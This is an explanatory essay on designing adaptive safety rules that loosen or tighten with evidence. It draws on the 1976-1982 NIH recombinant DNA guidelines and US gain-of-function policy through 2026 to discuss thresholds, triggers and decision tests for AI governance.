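# Designing AI safety rules that loosen or tighten as evidence accumulates

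## Why a safety rule needs a way to change

A safety rule sets the precautions that people must take when they build or use a hazardous technology. Regulators can base the rules for an old hazard, such as steam boilers, on a long record of accidents. A new technology has no such record, so its first rules rest on guesses about how likely harm is, how bad it would be and which precautions would help. Some of those guesses will be wrong. An adaptive rule allows for such errors by including an expiry date, a scheduled review, or a condition under which the rule becomes stricter or less strict. Regulators have used such provisions for air pollution, medicines and recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from one organism into another. AI companies and legislators now use them for AI.

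### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of the regulator's problem in 1980. While a technology is young, few people depend on it and its course is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up, according to Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*. By that stage, a technology has makers and customers with a stake in leaving it alone.

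Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks the dilemma is real but less severe than its strongest versions suggest. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, as when a new factory process emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power lacked that advantage because their worst accidents are rare and have complex causes, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The dilemma is more serious when the harm arises in a new way, when it depends on how people choose to use the technology, or when one name covers a shifting collection of activities. Parson puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

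Collingridge also thought the dilemma could be solved. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip his remedies, most of which amount to preferring decisions that are easy to undo. He used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and when nobody knows that cost in advance, he favoured options that need little investment. The same test applies to a safety rule, which is also a decision made in partial ignorance. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation as a technology with its own risks and recommends adaptive rules as the default for any emerging technology.

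An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, not from a programmer writing them out, so even its developer finds out what it can do largely by trying it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. The same model may draft a contract, find a flaw in a piece of software and explain a laboratory procedure. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that this breadth makes a model hard to test and makes it hard to say who is responsible for a given use. A model's abilities can also grow after the main round of training, through further training or more computing time spent on each question. Developers and outside testers therefore run *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do, here mainly in dangerous fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They may ask the model expert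 questions, give it a task to carry out on a computer, or compare how novices perform with and without its help. A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out.

Evaluations before release ease the dilemma but do not remove it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) repeats an observation from earlier work that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once the systems were in wide use.

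### Two ways to be wrong

A rule can be too loose for a real hazard or too strict for a harmless activity. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, includes examples of both from drug regulation. Kenneth Oye of MIT listed thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, and Vioxx, the painkiller that caused heart attacks, among the failures of regulation that was adaptive only in name. He also listed the patients with HIV or cancer who could not get new treatments early enough.

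These errors harm different people. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and enjoyed by particular people, whereas the harms tend to come late and be spread over everyone. When a rule is too loose, the harm therefore falls mostly on the public, including people who never used the product. When it is too strict, the developer loses sales and would-be users go without. The developer knows exactly what the rule costs and can hire a lawyer. A patient who dies waiting for a drug is in a worse position than the developer or the public, because usually nobody can identify the rule as the cause.

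An overly strict rule can also last for decades without anyone noticing whom it harms. At the same conference, the engineer Granger Morgan described "casting factors", the extra metal that regulators required in cast parts when casting was poorly understood. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Morgan worried that regulators would impose a similar requirement on 3-D printed metal parts and lose much of the benefit of printing them.

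Oye's account of the interests involved suggests that pressure from the people a rule harms won't correct every error in time. Established firms often like the existing rules because they grew up under them, and they fear that a rule open to revision will only ever become stricter. Regulators want to keep standards that they fought hard to get, and worry that frequent changes will look arbitrary and feed demands for deregulation. As a result, rules stay as they are. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, describe a case that doesn't fit a simple scale from loose to strict. In the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected exploding boilers. Their precautions were too strict about speed and too loose about boilers at the same time.

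A regulator who waits for the evidence is still making a choice, because the technology spreads in the meantime. However much a regulator should give up for the chance to learn first, Parson seems right to conclude that somebody must be able to tighten controls adopted under deep uncertainty, loosen them or change what they cover.

### The five parts of a rule that can move

In a hypothetical example, a city allows delivery robots on its pavements. Each robot may travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour, with a human attendant in sight. Operators report every injury that needs medical treatment, and the city checks the reports against hospital records. Each January, the transport inspector certifies the previous year's count. If there were more than three injuries per 100,000 kilometres, the speed limit drops to 4 kilometres an hour. If there were one or fewer, a single attendant may watch ten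 robots from a control room. If the inspector certifies nothing by the end of January, the existing limits stay.

| Part | In the robot rule | Another choice the city could have made |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Injuries per 100,000 km | Near misses, which are commoner but easier to leave out of a report |
| The threshold | Above three to tighten, one or fewer to relax | A single level for both |
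| The response | A lower speed limit, or fewer attendants | Suspension of the whole fleet |
| Who decides | The transport inspector | The operators, or the elected council |
| What happens if nobody acts | The limits stay | The limits lapse, or the robots stop |

Each part of the rule can undermine the others. The threshold for relaxing it, for example, is unreliable when there is little evidence, as there is early in a technology's life. Suppose the robots' true rate is three injuries per 100,000 kilometres and the fleet covers only 100,000 kilometres in the year. If accidents happen independently, there is about a one in five chance of counting one injury or none. The city would then withdraw attendants from robots three times as dangerous as the rule allows. Over a million kilometres, the chance of the same mistake is less than one in 40,000.

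The gap between one and three also prevents frequent switching. With a single threshold, a fleet hovering near it would flip between regimes every January. Computer modellers have to make the same choices explicitly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates an AI regulator that steps up its response at incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. In one mode of the program, the regulator must wait three rounds before repeating a voluntary commitment and ten before repeating a sanction, unless a critical incident occurs. The regulator's audits are advisory and cannot block a release, and that limit on its response matters at least as much as where the thresholds lie.

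As for who decides, Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge's followers call the Kehoe problem. In the 1930s one scientist was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. The rule had a measured quantity and a threshold, but no one was well placed to dispute them.

The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, is the easiest part of a rule for drafters to leave out, but leaving it out is still a choice. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with the certification of aircraft software, finds no current AI governance instrument that states when its own claims become outdated. The paper describes the default as "implicit permanent validity".

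### What sets off a change, and who makes it

A *trigger* is a condition written into a rule that changes what the rule requires once the condition is met. The simplest trigger is a date. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set day unless somebody renews it, while a review clause requires somebody to re-examine the rule but leaves it in force meanwhile. Dates need no measurement, but they arrive regardless of what anyone has learned. A trigger based on evidence, like the robot injury count, ties the change to what people have learned, provided that someone keeps collecting the evidence and reports it honestly.

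Other triggers are events, such as an accident, a new product, or a change to an approved system. The aviation standard DO-330 has some of the most exact event triggers. It defines which changes to a software tool require its maker to requalify it, and it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Less planned events have changed more rules, though. Oye noted that regulators often need a clearly defined trigger event before the public will accept a reform, and in practice that event has often been a disaster.

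Once the trigger is met, the change may be automatic, or it may be discretionary, meaning that an official must decide to make it. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, call automatic change "intrinsic". Their example is a carbon market of north-eastern US states, which releases extra permits from a reserve when the price passes a set level. Their example of discretionary change is the US air quality standards, which the regulator must review every five years and may then revise. Automatic change is quicker, but discretionary change can be broader because an official can respond to things the drafters never thought of. After hundreds of interviews about farm and water policy in Canada and India, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) similarly concluded that automatic adjustment suits conditions that policymakers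 can anticipate, while regular formal review suits those they cannot.

Writers on AI disagree about whether rules should specify in advance what triggers a change. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, wants legislators to pass laws now that would take effect automatically as models grow more powerful or as their effects on jobs or schools appear. Companies would know in advance what was coming, and politicians would not have to guess which future to legislate for. He sees a start in companies' *if-then commitments*, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get such help from it. But he thinks these commitments are insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties,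 and let each company judge for itself what is enough. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns against detailed rules that try to foresee every contingency. It sees advantages in open-ended standards that do not specify what information must arrive before a regulator may act. Such standards still need a steady supply of current information about what AI systems can do.

A fixed threshold is also weak because companies can aim just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a solution modeled on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. Requirements would tighten when AI capabilities surge and relax when progress slows, so that developers could not easily time their releases around them. But a moving threshold is also harder for honest developers to plan for, and planning was half of Skladany's case for automatic rules. Rules that change at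 regulators' discretion can be exploited too, because each review gives the most effective lobbyists a chance to shape them. El-Taliawi (2026) describes a paradox in research on adaptive policy, in which mechanisms meant to allow adjustment can produce entrenchment and opportunism.

Bennear and Wiener would choose between automatic and discretionary adjustment partly by asking whether regulators have enough data to set thresholds now. Regulators have enough for a carbon price, but probably not for most of the dangers people fear from frontier models, which favours some discretion or a mixture of the two. For example, the city could suspend its robots automatically after a death and let the inspector decide when they return. This guards against the worse error of leaving dangerous robots in operation, but it also makes the rule easier to tighten than to loosen, as firms fear. Even a fully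 automatic rule needs a person to certify the number of deaths.

### Precaution and its missing end

Many safety rules for new technologies start from the *precautionary principle*, the idea that uncertainty about a danger does not excuse inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out two often-quoted versions. The weaker, in the Rio Declaration from a 1992 United Nations conference, bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm to health or the environment even when no link between cause and effect has been established, and it requires whoever wants to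 carry on the activity to prove it safe.

Few people object to the Rio version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, attacks the strong version, arguing that it forbids everything because both regulating and not regulating carry risks. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people overlook one set of risks, especially forgone benefits. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle neither demands the removal of all risk nor ignores trade-offs, but shifts the burden of proof so that firms have to research a product's dangers before anyone gets hurt. This is a fair defence of the principle as a way of producing evidence, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection where delay is itself dangerous, as with the HIV drugs.

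People disagree even about which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or may be useless, and in every case it does some harm to the animals that drink there. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5, adding the chemical gives −5, −5 or −17 in the three cases, and doing nothing gives −12, 0 or −12. One reading of precaution is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which means doing nothing (−12 against −17). Another is to minimise the largest regret, the gap between the outcome and the best one possible in that case. That gap is at most 5 for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so minimising it means adding the chemical.

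Neither version of the principle specifies when precaution should end. The Rio text removes an excuse for delay but does not specify what later evidence would justify dropping a measure. The Wingspread text implies that precaution ends once the proponent has proved the activity safe, but it sets no standard of proof. It also requires an open and democratic process without naming anyone to judge the result. A regulator who applied either version to the robot rule would have a reason to require attendants but no figure at which to stop requiring them.

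## How biosafety rules were loosened and tightened

The biologists who first asked for precautions in gene splicing also named the conditions for ending them. Their worry started in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student working with Paul Berg at Stanford, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to a *plasmid*, a small loop of DNA that can carry genes into a bacterium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that she attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor that June. Its organiser, Robert Pollack, objected to the experiment because the bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and Berg's group dropped the plan.

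In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published an open letter in three journals. It asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to keep recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint advisers to write guidelines, and called for an international conference.

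That conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Its 150 participants included 52 foreign scientists, 16 representatives of the press and 4 lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). They had hardly any new measurements of the hazard, so they ended the pause by the letter's other route, containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. On that basis, most experiments could go ahead.

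NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) still had to estimate the risks. It first met the day after Asilomar and took until December to agree on draft guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH Director, wrote that the members had finally succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The committee itself wrote that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", and that most of the data needed to settle them did not exist.

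### The containment levels of 1976

NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned some experiments and matched the rest to two kinds of barrier. The first, *physical containment*, had four levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and at P3 air flowed inward through the whole laboratory. At P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The four levels were forerunners of today's biosafety levels 1 to 4, on which the AI company Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels.

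*Biological containment* meant using microbes that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses counted as EK1. For EK2, biologists crippled the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. The Guidelines allowed at most one cell in 100 million to maintain the foreign DNA under conditions where the strain should die. EK3 required further tests to confirm that the strain met this limit. Nobody had quantified the harm that surviving cells might cause.

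In a *shotgun experiment*, then a common procedure, a researcher cut up all the DNA of an animal such as a mouse and put the unsorted fragments into bacteria, so nobody knew which gene a given bacterium would receive. For mouse DNA in K-12, the Guidelines required P3 and EK2. Monkey or human DNA needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. The committee set a lower level for DNA from primate embryos because embryonic tissue was less likely to contain viruses picked up from outside.

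The Guidelines also set a condition for relaxing containment. Once a researcher had rigorously characterised a clone of the mouse DNA and had sufficient evidence that it was free of harmful genes, work with that clone could move down to P2 and EK1. NIH had to approve the change, and the Guidelines did not define "sufficient". Tightening was easier because it needed no approval. A scientist who judged that an experiment needed more containment than the Guidelines prescribed had a duty to add it.

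### Thirty months without a revision

The Guidelines were to be reviewed at least once a year. The first revision took effect on 2 January 1979, thirty months after they appeared, although Fredrickson thought they clearly needed one within six months. He thought the molecular biologists who drafted them should have consulted more experts on infection, who had a better sense of how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

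He blamed the delay partly on NIH, which had promised frequent revision without setting a procedure for it. Officials lacked the discretion to make even minor changes, so the RAC rewrote the whole text at once, and opponents of the research could attack NIH's process. Environmental law also required NIH to study the effects of issuing the Guidelines, and it did not finish that study until October 1977. NIH published a first draft of the revision in September 1977, held a two-day hearing in December and published a second draft in July 1978. The second draft and its supporting documents filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. Talbot says NIH sent copies to more than 2,500 people, gave them 60 days to comment and received 170 responses. It then held another hearing.

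All this time, the strict 1976 rules stayed in force by default. NIH had promised to review them every year but had no quick way to change them. Fredrickson noted that the British had started with minimum rules and let them develop case by case, rather like common law.

In December 1978 NIH added to the Guidelines a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed the proposal and the written comments in open session and voted, and then the NIH Director made the final decision. NIH also expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know fields such as law, public health or the environment. Each university's own biosafety committee had to include two people from outside the university to represent the local community. These changes gave critics more notice and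 more committee seats. In return, scientists got quicker revisions, with NIH amending the Guidelines about every three months from then on.

### One experiment from 1976 to 1982

Johnson (1982) estimated in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so changing the rules for this one strain affected most of the field. The mouse experiment shows how far the requirements fell.

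| Date | Shotgun cloning of mouse DNA in K-12 |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | P3 laboratory and a crippled EK2 strain |
| December 1978 | Less containment than in 1976, as for most experiments |
| January 1980 | P1 and ordinary K-12 in most cases, with notice to the university's committee instead of NIH |
| November 1980 | No further cut in containment; NIH lowered levels for other host cells and changed the notification rules |
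| July 1981 | Exempt |
| April 1982 | Still exempt, under Guidelines that remained mandatory for other work |

The Guidelines nearly became voluntary. In April 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning them into a code of good practice, with lower containment for most experiments and no penalties. A working group of the RAC opposed making the rules voluntary, but the RAC still published a similar proposal of its own. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, proposed instead keeping the rules mandatory for every institution with NIH funding and still requiring advance review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the RAC chose her version by 17 votes to 3.

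That vote separated the question of how much a rule should require now from the question of whether anyone should keep the power to require more. Keeping the framework mandatory burdened K-12 researchers very little, since their work was exempt, and it meant NIH would not have to rebuild its authority if a hazard turned up. The committee soon found other uses for that authority. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how, as fears about laboratory work faded in the early 1980s, attention moved to the release of modified organisms into the environment, and then to experiments that put genes into human patients.

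### The evidence that K-12 was safe

Bacteriologists isolated *E. coli* K-12 from a patient in California in 1922, and laboratories have grown it ever since. After decades in laboratories, it had lost much of what a bacterium needs to compete in the gut. In 1975 two British bacteriologists, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, separately reported on volunteers who had swallowed large doses of it. The strain disappeared from the volunteers' stools within days and passed few or none of its plasmids to the bacteria already living in their guts. Samuel Formal, of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, had tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from *Shigella*, which causes one form of dysentery.

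In June 1977 specialists in gut infections reviewed this kind of evidence with molecular biologists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Talbot summarises their consensus as being that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson's narrower version refers only to an *epidemic* pathogen, as did the workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, when he reported the result to Fredrickson. The difference matters because a bacterium that lodged in one technician's gut and made a hormone there might harm the technician without spreading to anyone else.

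Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a very small amount can infect a mouse and the infection leaves antibodies that are easy to find. If bacteria carrying the whole viral genome could infect an animal, the infection should have been detectable. The team inserted polyoma DNA into K-12, gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and then looked for antibodies.

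The Guidelines required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, for cloning an animal virus, so the researchers had to use some of the strictest containment available to test whether it was necessary. In May 1977 a plaintiff also sued to block the study. The court refused an injunction in March 1978, after finding that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences.

Rowe and Martin's teams published their results in March 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice, whether eaten or injected. Some mice did become infected when researchers injected DNA, or bacterial viruses, carrying two copies joined end to end, an arrangement from which a complete viral genome can break free. Even these preparations were far less infectious than polyoma itself. Most readers concluded that cloning a virus in K-12 made it safer to handle. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature*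 later that year that the positive results deserved more attention, because they showed viral DNA reaching an animal by a route that does not exist in nature. Both readings fit the data, which were strong evidence about living K-12 with a single viral insert but weaker evidence about other hosts, or about genes for toxins and hormones.

### The dispute over why the rules changed

Two historians of the episode doubt that evidence was the main reason the rules were loosened. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argue that biologists who wanted to get on with their research, and who feared legislation, narrowed the question until it had a reassuring answer. The early debate was broader than the later one. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, people in the 1970s also asked whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether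 the technique would lead to genetically engineering humans, while the experts at Falmouth discussed whether one strain could start an epidemic. Wright adds that companies and foreign competitors were entering the field just as controls began to loosen, and that laboratories under strict rules worried about falling behind.

The dates support part of this charge. NIH relaxed the Guidelines in December 1978, three months before the polyoma results appeared in print. It first proposed a programme of risk research in April 1979 and settled the plan that September. NIH therefore first relaxed the rules before it funded much of the research that might have justified doing so. Later writers would use the term "planned adaptation" for a commitment to do the research first and then revise the rules. The exemption of July 1981 began with a letter to the RAC from representatives of the university biosafety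 committees, who had a stake in the outcome.

The commercial part of the charge is harder to establish. The Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms in June 1980, and Genentech, the first big gene-splicing company, sold shares to the public that October, but NIH had already made its largest cut to the K-12 rules in January. The Guidelines bound only laboratories with federal money. More than a dozen bills in Congress to regulate the research had failed, and companies complied by choice. Companies still had an interest in looser rules because they followed the Guidelines and relied on university scientists, but none of this shows that their interest decided the outcome.

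Defenders of the relaxation point out that by 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. That is good evidence that the work caused no epidemics, which people would have noticed, but weaker evidence that it caused no mild illness among laboratory workers. Defenders can also cite Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and appointed a review board of citizens, including Krimsky. None of the members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with a few extra restrictions. Those rules were still the strict version, so the recommendation is weak evidence about the later cuts.

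Wright and Krimsky seem right about the timing and about how narrow the question became. Pressure from scientists probably explains why NIH moved when it did, but that does not mean it moved in the wrong direction, and evidence after 1978 mostly supported what it had done. The 1982 vote also counts against the simplest version of the charge, because a committee full of biologists declined to free their own field from binding rules.

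### Pathogen research from 2014 to 2025

US policy on dangerous pathogens mostly became stricter. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Research that gives a pathogen a new property like this is called *gain-of-function* research. Supporters hoped to learn which natural strains to watch, while opponents feared that the research itself would cause a pandemic.

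The government kept funding the research until October 2014, when the White House paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. It said the pause would last until it had a new policy. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled anthrax, and workers on the NIH campus had found forgotten vials of smallpox. Neither incident involved a gain-of-function experiment, but both were evidence about how reliably good laboratories contain pathogens, which affects every estimate of the risk from such experiments.

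The funding pause ended in December 2017. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that NIH would put proposals for this research through an extra layer of review before deciding whether to fund them. The government had commissioned a long analysis of risks and benefits during the pause, but it had no numerical risk threshold for resuming funding. Officials lifted the pause once they had a procedure for judging each project, much as the scientists at Asilomar had ended their own pause once they had containment measures.

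Covid-19 reopened the question, and people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or spread from animals. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that merged two older systems of oversight, one for research that others could misuse and one for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Universities spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling his science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains. No laboratory had yet worked under the 2024 policy, so nobody could have had evidence that it was failing.

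The order also called for a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" while officials wrote the replacement policy. NIH carried this out in June. According to its notice, which the University of Maine reproduced for its researchers, NIH would terminate projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or in countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the others at least until the new policy was in place. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* instead reported an end to all such funding.

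The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. The order set no penalty for lateness, and the suspension continued. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the White House released it on 28 July. The delay had little consequence for officials, but scientists could not work on their suspended projects.

### The policy of July 2026

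Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of named pathogens. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to any biological agent, and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a move from a limited list to a test of what the research could lead to. The policy classifies an experiment as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and is also capable of "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. Making an agent more harmful includes creating *mirror organisms*, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

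Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition. If a project only *could* produce one of the outcomes, an agency may fund it after a new independent body has reviewed it and recommended going ahead. "Could" means experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists have to classify their own proposals in writing, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly comes to meet the full definition must stop the work at once and report the change within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report the change can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

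The 2026 policy has no matching trigger for relaxation. It rules out research whose risks clearly outweigh its benefits "in any circumstance", whereas in 1976 the RAC described its banned experiments as ones that nobody should attempt "at the present time". The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years and consider new risks from advances in science and problems in carrying it out, but the review clause doesn't describe evidence that would move an experiment out of the prohibited class. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the ban as the first explicit prohibition on such work. The main pressures behind it appear to have been the pandemic and a change of president, and there was no new measurement of the risk comparable to the polyoma experiments.

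Scientists had mixed reactions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that vague wording would complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long advocated stricter controls but thought the policy might turn out either too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. According to the same report, 40 projects have been paused since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

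NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that paused research would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one passage (until 17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (until 16 January 2027). On 24 November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the NIH guidance as something to watch for, so NIH had missed the earlier deadline. The suspension continues by default until both the guidance and the new review system exist.

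NIH is also preparing to replace the Guidelines of 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to extend oversight from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general while removing paperwork for low-risk research. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that the new rules would cover natural disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions, even when no gene splicing is involved. Universities would give NIH a written assurance every four years instead of updating their committee registrations annually. They would have to report every incident at the two highest biosafety levels, including potential exposures. Comments closed on 19 October, and the draft is still under consideration.

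### A fixed strain and a changing hazard

K-12 was unusually convenient to regulate. Laboratories around the world used the same strain, so one group's test in mice or volunteers gave the others evidence about their own bacteria. Experience could also accumulate. If *n* independent trials of the same procedure cause no harm, the chance of harm per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A million harmless clones would put that limit at about three in a million. Real clones are less alike than the formula requires, and someone has to be looking for harm, but with numbers this large a regulator can tolerate some error.

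There are far fewer gain-of-function projects than there were experiments with E. coli K-12, and 40 projects without an accident would show only that the chance of one per project was below about 7%. That limit is far too high when an accident might cause a pandemic. More experience would also help less than it did with K-12, because many gain-of-function experiments are designed to change the properties that determine how dangerous a pathogen is. A safe record with one flu virus is useful evidence about the laboratory's doors, filters and training, but poor evidence about the next virus, which may spread more easily than any the laboratory has handled.

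Rules can list microbes such as E. coli K-12 or the 1918 flu virus, and scientists know whether they are working with a listed microbe, but a list cannot include a microbe that nobody has made yet. A test based on consequences covers new microbes. However, it requires scientists to predict the result of an experiment that they are proposing precisely because they don't know the result, and competent people will predict differently.

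A regulator can still relax the rules for a changing hazard by exempting particular organisms and procedures instead of the whole activity. The 1976 Guidelines, for example, allowed lower containment for a clone that researchers had fully characterised, but kept the shotgun experiment that produced it at P3. The paused tuberculosis projects look suited to a similar approach. Reviewers could examine each modified strain for transmissibility and drug resistance, and let a project resume if its strains showed no increase in either.

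## When waiting for evidence is worth its cost

A tuberculosis researcher whose project NIH paused in 2025 loses time even if her strains turn out to be harmless. Economists have worked out, under simplifying assumptions, when it is worth keeping a strict rule until better evidence arrives, despite such losses.

### The expected-loss test

The simplest test compares the cost of a strict rule with the expected harm it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the activity causes serious harm without the rule, *L* the size of that harm and *c* the cost of the rule, all over the same period. The regulator keeps the rule while *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the rule, the rule is justified whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, even if the activity is 98% likely to be harmless.

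The cost *c* covers everything people give up because of the rule, plus any harm the rule itself causes, which *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* calls countervailing harm. *L* should include only harm that the rule would prevent. If the rule would prevent only one such disaster in ten, it is worth having only when the chance of harm exceeds 10%, not 1%.

The obvious objection that nobody knows *p* doesn't rule out using the test, because a regulator only needs to know which side of the threshold *p* is on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI because there are no past data to check the estimate against. But if the threshold is 1% and credible estimates run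 from 2% to 20%, the disagreement makes no difference to the decision. If they run from 0.01% to 10%, the test doesn't settle the decision, and evidence that narrowed the range would be worth a lot. The test also gives little guidance to anyone who counts the possible loss as human extinction, because *L* is then so large that almost any *p* justifies almost any rule.

### The value of keeping the choice open

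So far we have assumed that the regulator decides only once. In practice she can often decide again next year, when she knows more, unless her first decision did something permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for wilderness, where development can be postponed but not undone. They showed that the chance to learn adds to the value of preserving the land, even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists call the extra value *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the planner is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and delay brings new information.

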